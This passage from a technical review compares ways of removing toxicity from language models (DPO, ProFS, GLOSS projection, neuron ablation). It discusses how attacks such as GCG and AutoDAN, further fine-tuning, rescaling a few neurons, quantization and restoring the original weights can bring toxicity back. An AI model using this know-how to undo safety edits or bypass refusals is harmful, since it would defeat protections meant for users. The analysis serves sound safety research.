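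Measuring rank cannot distinguish a constant shift from the deletion of one direction, because both change every state along a single direction and so produce rank-one changes. Raina and colleagues summarize their result as $\Delta\mathbf{h}\approx\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$, where the amount $\alpha$ can vary with the prompt. Both kinds of edit fit that formula. One could separate them by scaling $\mathbf{v}$ to unit length and plotting $\alpha$ against the original model's component along $\mathbf{v}$. A constant shift would give a flat line, and a deletion would give a line with slope −1. Raina and colleagues report how well the directions of the shifts agree, but not this relationship.

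Zhang and colleagues' other experiment suggests that DPO changes how attention layers affect the right answer without eliminating the effects that hurt it, at least on ConFiQA. They removed the output of each of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers in turn and measured the change in the score gap between the right and wrong answers, which showed whether the layer normally helps or hurts. After DPO, the average effect of a layer had changed by 1.00 unit, and 8 layers had switched between helping and hurting. Yet 11 layers still hurt on average, 8 of them clearly so. Similarly, DPO leaves nearly half of the neurons in the toxicity models moving the wrong way.

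This rearrangement is compatible with a low-rank shift, because a shift in an early layer can change what every later layer does. It fits poorly with deletion, which cancels both helpful and harmful output.

### What carries over to toxicity

The toxicity pairs should produce a lower-rank shift than assistant data, because they contrast a single property and PPLM steered the toxic texts along one direction. Four constant vectors changed sentiment in GPT-2-large, which supports the same prediction. But one direction may not be enough, since subtracting the probe's direction never matched DPO in the models Yang and colleagues studied.

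None of these studies compares the total weight change of a DPO model with a toxic subspace. For the GPT-2 medium model tuned to reduce toxicity, an SVD of the activation shifts in each layer would show how low-rank those shifts are.

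## What remains after each method, and how easily toxicity can return

Two models with the same toxicity score can still behave differently when someone prompts them more aggressively, trains them further or alters their weights, depending on what each method left in place. *Projecting Out the Malice* (ACL, July 2026) examines whether toxicity resides in individual neurons or in directions that many neurons share. It proposes GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), a projection method that deletes the same toxic subspace from every layer it edits.

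### Why removing toxic neurons barely helps

In one of the paper's experiments, switching off the 500 neurons whose value vectors are most similar to a toxicity probe reduced toxicity on the challenge prompts by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a 2025 model with 600 million parameters. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that suppressing more neurons sometimes made toxicity rebound.

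The paper's explanation is that the remaining neurons can combine to write the same content. Suppose the residual stream had two entries, toxicity and topic, and two neurons had the value vectors $(0.3, 0.8)$ and $(0.3, -0.8)$. Each has a cosine of 0.35 with the toxic direction, so a search for the most toxic neurons could easily miss both. If both have an activation of 1, they add $(0.6, 0)$ to the stream, all of it in the toxicity entry. A projection sets the first entry of each vector to zero, so together they add nothing.

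Such combinations almost certainly exist in real models. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors per layer but only 1,024 entries in the stream, so even without the 500 neurons, some combination of the remaining value vectors can produce practically any direction.

However, the experiment does not show that other neurons compensated. Those neurons, together with attention, may have been producing most of the toxicity all along, as Yang and colleagues' patching results suggest. If they do compensate, their output along the toxic direction should grow once the 500 neurons are turned off, but the paper does not report this measurement.

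The rebound could have a simpler cause. Most of the highly toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium have slightly negative average activations, so switching them off also removes their small contribution against toxicity.

Whichever explanation is right, DPO loses little by leaving the toxic neurons in place. Deleting 500 of them would not have achieved much.

### One subspace per layer or one for the whole network

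ProFS computes separate toxic directions for each layer. To check whether this works in every layer, the GLOSS paper applied SVD to 500 pairs and listed the tokens that each layer's first direction promotes. In GPT-2 medium, with layers numbered from 0, the tokens are obscenities in layers 13 and 14. They include "Painter" and "proper" in layer 0, are single letters in layer 22, and are "and", "the" and "a" in layer 23. Qwen3-0.6B also has toxic directions in some middle and upper layers, but the tokens for its last layer include "Conference" and "Broadcasting".

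The description of ProFS as "denoised" needs qualification because SVD keeps any large, consistent difference, whether or not it is toxic. In a layer with little toxic signal, the leading singular vectors capture something else. ProFS avoids this problem in the lowest layers by not editing them, but it does edit the top layers.

The test may exaggerate the problem for ProFS, though. GLOSS finds its directions in each MLP's output, while ProFS finds them in the residual stream. In the top layers, that stream still contains what the middle layers added, so ProFS's directions there may be cleaner.

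GLOSS uses SVD to find candidate directions in each layer. It counts how many of each direction's top tokens appear on a list of bad words and keeps only the directions that score well above average. Principal component analysis then reduces these to a single subspace. The edit has the same form as in ProFS, $W \to (I-P)W$, but GLOSS uses the same $P$ in every edited layer. In the six models of the main comparison, the subspace has 5 to 14 directions, less than 0.5% of the stream's dimensions.

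The word list gives GLOSS information that ProFS lacks about which words people consider toxic. It also favors obscenities, which toxicity classifiers are especially sensitive to. The filter may also have a flaw, because SVD leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary but the published algorithm scores only the tokens at one end. It could therefore discard a toxic direction that points the other way.

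Deleting the same subspace from every edited layer prevents any edited MLP from writing along the deleted directions. Deleting a different subspace from each layer does not guarantee this. Suppose ProFS deletes one direction in each of two layers and the two directions are 30 degrees apart. If a value vector in the second layer points exactly along the first layer's deleted direction, the edit leaves a quarter of its component along that direction, because $1-\cos^2 30^\circ = 0.25$. The second layer can therefore still write some of what the edit removed from the first.

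The best evidence that layers share toxic directions comes from Duan and colleagues, who found that the five most toxic directions from different layers of GPT-2 medium were nearly parallel. Some directions in other layers are less closely aligned, so GLOSS keeps several.

The ACL paper also takes a toxic direction $\mathbf{d}$ from a middle layer, adds 100 times that direction to the average activations of the first and last layers, and finds that the top tokens become obscenities. This is much weaker evidence. For an average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, the score of token $t$ becomes

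$$\mathbf{e}_t\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{x}}+100\,\mathbf{d}) = \mathbf{e}_t\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} + 100\,\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

With a large enough multiplier, the second term determines the top tokens at any layer, even if no other layer uses $\mathbf{d}$.

### Scores on six models

*Projecting Out the Malice* compares GLOSS with ProFS, DPO and supervised safety fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on harmless examples. The projections used 500 pairs and the two training methods used 2,000. The table gives toxicity on the challenge prompts, with perplexity in brackets:

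| Model | Unedited | Safety tuning | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 (11.85) | 0.441 (12.83) | 0.368 (12.85) | 0.277 (14.67) | 0.262 (14.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 (10.60) | 0.415 (10.73) | 0.392 (11.28) | 0.317 (12.47) | 0.253 (11.38) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 (9.67) | 0.416 (9.53) | 0.292 (9.92) | 0.227 (10.75) | 0.214 (10.14) |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 (13.24) | 0.429 (13.18) | 0.367 (13.96) | 0.374 (14.53) | 0.283 (14.27) |
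| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 (9.71) | 0.368 (10.88) | 0.275 (10.71) | 0.296 (11.59) | 0.245 (11.16) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 (15.76) | 0.387 (15.86) | 0.291 (15.16) | 0.231 (18.76) | 0.228 (17.37) |

GLOSS has the lowest toxicity in every model and always raises perplexity less than ProFS. The improvement over ProFS is large in Qwen3-8B and GPT-J but negligible in Gemma, and the paper gives no error bars. GLOSS also ranks first on a second set of about 1,500 longer prompts.

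ProFS reduces toxicity more than DPO in four of the six models on the challenge prompts, but slightly less in Qwen3-8B and Gemma on the longer prompts. It has the highest perplexity in every row, and its continuations were more repetitive than DPO's in all six models. The DPO baseline is again the lightly trained one, so these scores do not show how far DPO could reduce toxicity.

For GPT-J, the new table gives DPO a toxicity score of 0.367, but Uppaal and colleagues reported 43.67%. The perplexities for the unedited model, DPO and ProFS are identical to theirs, and the toxicity scores for the unedited model and ProFS match after rounding. With the older DPO score, ProFS would be clearly ahead of DPO on this model.

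Two control experiments support the choice of subspace. Without the filtering step, toxicity in Qwen3-8B rises from 0.253 to 0.298 and perplexity from 11.38 to 15.24. Deleting a random subspace of the same size does not lower toxicity (0.462), so the reduction does not come from general damage to the model. However, the random deletion raises perplexity to 13.83, which is odd because eight random directions out of 4,096 should contain only about 0.2% of the matrix's output.

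The paper also varied the number of pairs. In GPT-2 medium, ProFS achieved most of its effect with only 50 pairs. In Qwen3-8B, GLOSS with 50 pairs lowered toxicity only from 0.452 to 0.428, about an eighth of the reduction it achieved with 500. Even with filtering, GLOSS seems to need a few hundred pairs in larger models.

### What a projection leaves in place

After a projection, attention and the unedited layers can still write toxicity. Apart from the final normalization, the toxic component that reaches the output is a sum of four terms:

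$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{embeddings}} + \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{attention}} + \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{unedited MLPs}} + \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{edited MLPs}}$$

GLOSS sets only the last term to zero. ProFS removes less of that term because each layer deletes its own directions. In GPT-2, every MLP also adds a constant bias vector, which the published projection formula does not change.

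The other terms are unlikely to be small. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only MLP layers and suggest studying attention next. Toxification Reversal, which acts only on attention heads, lowered toxicity in GPT-2 medium almost as much as ProFS did. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) describes an edit to both attention and MLP output matrices, based on the difference between average activations on toxic and non-toxic texts.

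The model can also still produce toxic words after a projection. If an obscenity's vector has a cosine of 0.4 with the deleted subspace, the component outside that subspace has 92% of the vector's length, and the model can still raise the word's probability through that component.

Toxic meaning can also survive in ordinary words. *Projecting Out the Malice* shows continuations of a news-style sentence about a man who "shoved his hand" somewhere. The unedited Qwen3-14B's continuation explicitly described a sexual assault and scored 0.986 for toxicity. After GLOSS, the continuation still described him pulling the woman towards him and trying to kiss her, but it scored only 0.172.

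### Hostile prompts

The challenge prompts provoke toxic output, but they weren't written to defeat a particular defense. Automated attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN search for prompts that make a model produce unwanted text. The GLOSS paper tested both attacks on its three larger Qwen3 models and reports substantially lower toxicity than in undefended models.

This is direct evidence that a projection can help against hostile prompts, but it does not show that a projection helps more than DPO, because the paper describes no comparison with DPO under attack. The paper also does not specify whether the attacks targeted the edited models or the originals. An attack prepared for the original model would be an easier test for the edited one.

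ProFS does not seem to have been tested this way. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 papers in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* and listed no robustness evaluation for it. They left weight edits out of their own attack experiments, saying that these edits mainly target toxic language, which their safety tests did not cover.

The closest experiments concern harmful requests rather than insults. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set individual weights to zero if they supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. These were about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. In all three models, this made harmful answers much rarer, even under attacks that normally bypass refusals. Zeroing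 weights identified using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, including hate speech.

These results suggest that deleting weights can protect a model even after its refusals fail. However, Orgad and colleagues deleted scattered individual weights, whereas a projection changes every value vector in a layer.

They also repeated the deletion on successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. Before DPO, once they disabled refusal, they could no longer remove harmful answers without damaging other abilities, but from the DPO stage onwards they could. Preference tuning may therefore reorganize which weights produce which behaviors, even if each weight changes very little. This complicates the view that DPO leaves the weights unchanged and works around them.

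DPO leaves the toxic value vectors intact, so a prompt that activates their neurons can still make them write toxicity. After projection, no prompt can make an edited MLP write along the deleted directions. This suggests that the methods differ in how easily toxicity can return, but nobody has measured the difference. An attacker could still get toxic output from the projected model through attention, the lower layers or directions outside the subspace, so the mechanisms alone don't show which model is harder to attack overall.

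### Further fine-tuning

A projection edits the weights once and places no constraint on later training. Suppose someone trains the edited model on text that it would have found easier to predict before the edit. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, one token changes a layer's value matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{m}^\top, \qquad P\,\Delta W = \eta\,(P\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{m}^\top$$

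where $\mathbf{m}$ holds the activations of the layer's neurons and $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction in which the stream should move to make the token more likely. The second expression is the part of the change that falls inside the deleted subspace. Unless $\mathbf{g}$ happens to have no component there, training starts to put one back.

Relearning need not take large changes either. ProFS does not edit the keys, so many of the neurons that used to respond to toxic contexts probably still do, and training only has to restore what they write. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a deleted direction of length 1, the smallest change that makes a layer write an amount $c$ along it for given activations is

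$$\Delta W = \frac{c\,\mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{m}^\top}{\|\mathbf{m}\|^2}$$

Suppose 400 neurons have an activation of 0.5 and the others are at zero. For the layer to write 5 units of toxicity, each of the 400 value vectors has to move by only 0.025. This spreads the change across many neurons, as DPO does.

A DPO model keeps the toxic value vectors as well, so further training only has to shift the residual stream until their neurons fire again. This may make toxicity even easier to restore than in a projected model, but that depends on the training text and on how much toxicity comes from the unedited parts. No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a DPO model and a ProFS model in the same way and measured how quickly toxicity returns.

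Studies of erased knowledge give some idea of how easily toxicity might return. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter. They tested each model with multiple-choice questions after the removal, and again after fine-tuning it on a few paragraphs about the concept. RMU and CRISP are existing methods that remove knowledge by fine-tuning MLP layers. Suslik et al. add EMBER, which removes concept-related components from the embeddings of a small number of tokens.

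| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy after erasure (%) | After relearning (%) | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 77% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 40% |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 82% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 44% |
| Projection of MLP weights with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 11% |

The original model scored 84.4%, and guessing would give 25%. When only the MLP layers were edited, RMU and CRISP models regained around four fifths of their lost score through relearning. Editing the embeddings as well cut this recovery roughly in half. ProFS doesn't edit the embeddings, so these results give reason to doubt that it would resist relearning well.

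The last row is more encouraging for projections. The projection method used there finds directions in MLP activations and deletes them from the MLP weights, much as ProFS does, and the model regained only 6 percentage points. But that result comes from combining the projection with EMBER, so it can't be attributed to the projection alone. Without EMBER, the projection also erased less, leaving accuracy at 43.8%.

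Erasing obscenities from the embeddings could do more damage than erasing a term tied to factual knowledge, such as "Hogwarts". Obscenities are common words, and a model has to recognize them to respond sensibly to a hostile message.

Orgad and colleagues also tested relearning by fine-tuning on harmful examples. This largely restored the behaviour they had removed, although some answers had the form of harmful advice without usable content. They conclude that the deletion disrupted the model's ability to produce harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

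Harmless training can undo edits as well. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) studied facts inserted into models by editing their weights. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, the success of these edits fell by 38% on average when all weights were trainable, and by 29–30% with two methods that train only small added matrices. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts inserted into GPT-2 XL survived later training less well than facts from the model's original training.

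These studies concern inserted facts, and deleted toxicity may be more stable. Training on encyclopedia articles is unlikely to make a model relearn insults, but training on web forums might. In both cases, the change inside the deleted subspace depends on $P\mathbf{g}$, which can point towards toxicity or away from it.

The evidence is more direct for models that developers have tuned to be safer, but it is not specific to DPO. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* that a small amount of further training on ordinary data could significantly change the toxicity of Gemma, Llama and Phi models. Toxicity also varied in ways that were hard to predict among versions that members of the public had fine-tuned.

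Fine-tuning can weaken both deliberate weight edits and ordinary safety tuning. To test which method's reduction in toxicity lasts longer, one could take a ProFS model and a DPO model with equal toxicity and perplexity and fine-tune both on the same text. The unedited GPT-2 should get the same training as a control, since the text may change its toxicity too.

### Small changes to the weights

Lee and colleagues brought toxicity in a DPO-tuned GPT-2 medium back to its level before tuning by rescaling the keys of seven neurons. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model edited by weight projection. Rescaling keys in an edited layer should not bring toxicity back, because the neurons there no longer have a toxic component to amplify.

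How easily toxicity can return after ProFS depends on which layers it edits. Lee and colleagues list neuron 771 in layer 12 as toxic, which is the thirteenth layer counting from one. An edit to layers 15 to 24 leaves this neuron's value vector intact, so making the neuron fire more could still increase toxicity. An edit that starts at layer 11 would remove the vector's component along that layer's toxic directions.

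Targeted changes like this are very different from random noise. DPO changes each weight only slightly, but it works because many tiny contributions point the same way. In the earlier illustration, the contributions of 77,824 neurons added up to about 7.8. Random contributions of the same size would mostly cancel and typically add up to only 0.03. By this estimate, a DPO model should easily survive noise as small as its own weight changes. A projected model should too, because slight noise puts only a slight random component back into the deleted subspace.

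People often store models at lower precision to save memory, which rounds the weights. Suppose DPO increases each weight by 0.001 and rounding then moves every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Most weights end up where they would have without DPO, but about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and ends up 0.01 higher, so the average increase is still 0.001. DPO's coordinated shift can therefore survive, although rounding adds noise that may harm the model in other ways. Rounding after a projection puts a small random component back into the subspace that the projection removed. Both predictions follow from arithmetic, not from experiments on these models.

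*Erased or Dormant?* (2025), which studies how concepts are erased from generative models, gives a general reason why targeted changes can bring a concept back. If a method suppresses the concept only under certain conditions, a small change to the prompt or the weights can make it reappear. This applies to DPO in GPT-2, where the toxic neurons' activations stay low only while their input from the residual stream stays shifted. The deletion in an edited MLP doesn't depend on such a condition, but there is no comparable guarantee for the rest of a projected model.

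### Exact reversal

Restoring the original weights exactly is a separate problem from making a model toxic again. A projection destroys information because it can map different weights to the same edited weights. If the first entry of a value vector represents toxicity, the projection turns both $(0.9, 0.4)$ and $(-0.9, 0.4)$ into $(0, 0.4)$. Nobody can tell from the result whether the original neuron promoted toxicity or suppressed it.

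An SVD of the edited matrix would identify which directions were removed. In GPT-2 medium, a layer's value matrix can normally write in all 1,024 dimensions of the stream, but after an edit with $k=2$ it cannot write along two directions. The edit erases how far each neuron's value vector extended along those directions, which is two numbers for each of the layer's 4,096 neurons.

Anyone who has the original weights can recover these numbers. Let $V_k$ be the matrix whose columns are the $k$ deleted directions, so that $P = V_kV_k^\top$. Then

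$$W = W^{\text{edited}} + V_k\left(V_k^\top W\right)$$

The last term is a matrix of rank at most $k$, so all its columns are combinations of the $k$ deleted directions. Saving $V_k$ and $V_k^\top W$ takes $2{,}048 + 8{,}192 = 10{,}240$ numbers per layer, or 102,400 for the ten layers from 15 to 24. Adding their product back restores the old weights, apart from tiny rounding errors.

DPO has a similarly simple inverse. If the weights before and after training are $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{DPO}}$, then

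$$\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{DPO}} - \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \theta_{\text{DPO}} - \theta_0$$

The tuned weights alone do not determine $\Delta$, so this also requires the original model or a stored copy of $\Delta$. When DPO changes every parameter of GPT-2 medium, $\Delta$ contains about 355 million numbers, roughly 3,500 times as many as the ProFS record. With LoRA, $\Delta$ takes much less space to store, and removing the added matrices restores the original model.

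If someone has trained the model further since the edit, adding back the deleted component or subtracting $\Delta$ may not restore the original behaviour. Either operation would leave the later changes in place, and the model learned those changes while the edit was present.

When a model's original weights are public, as GPT-2's are, anyone can recover the information that a projection destroys by downloading them. The loss matters more when a developer releases only the edited model. Outsiders then cannot restore the original weights exactly, but they can still train the model to write toxic text again.
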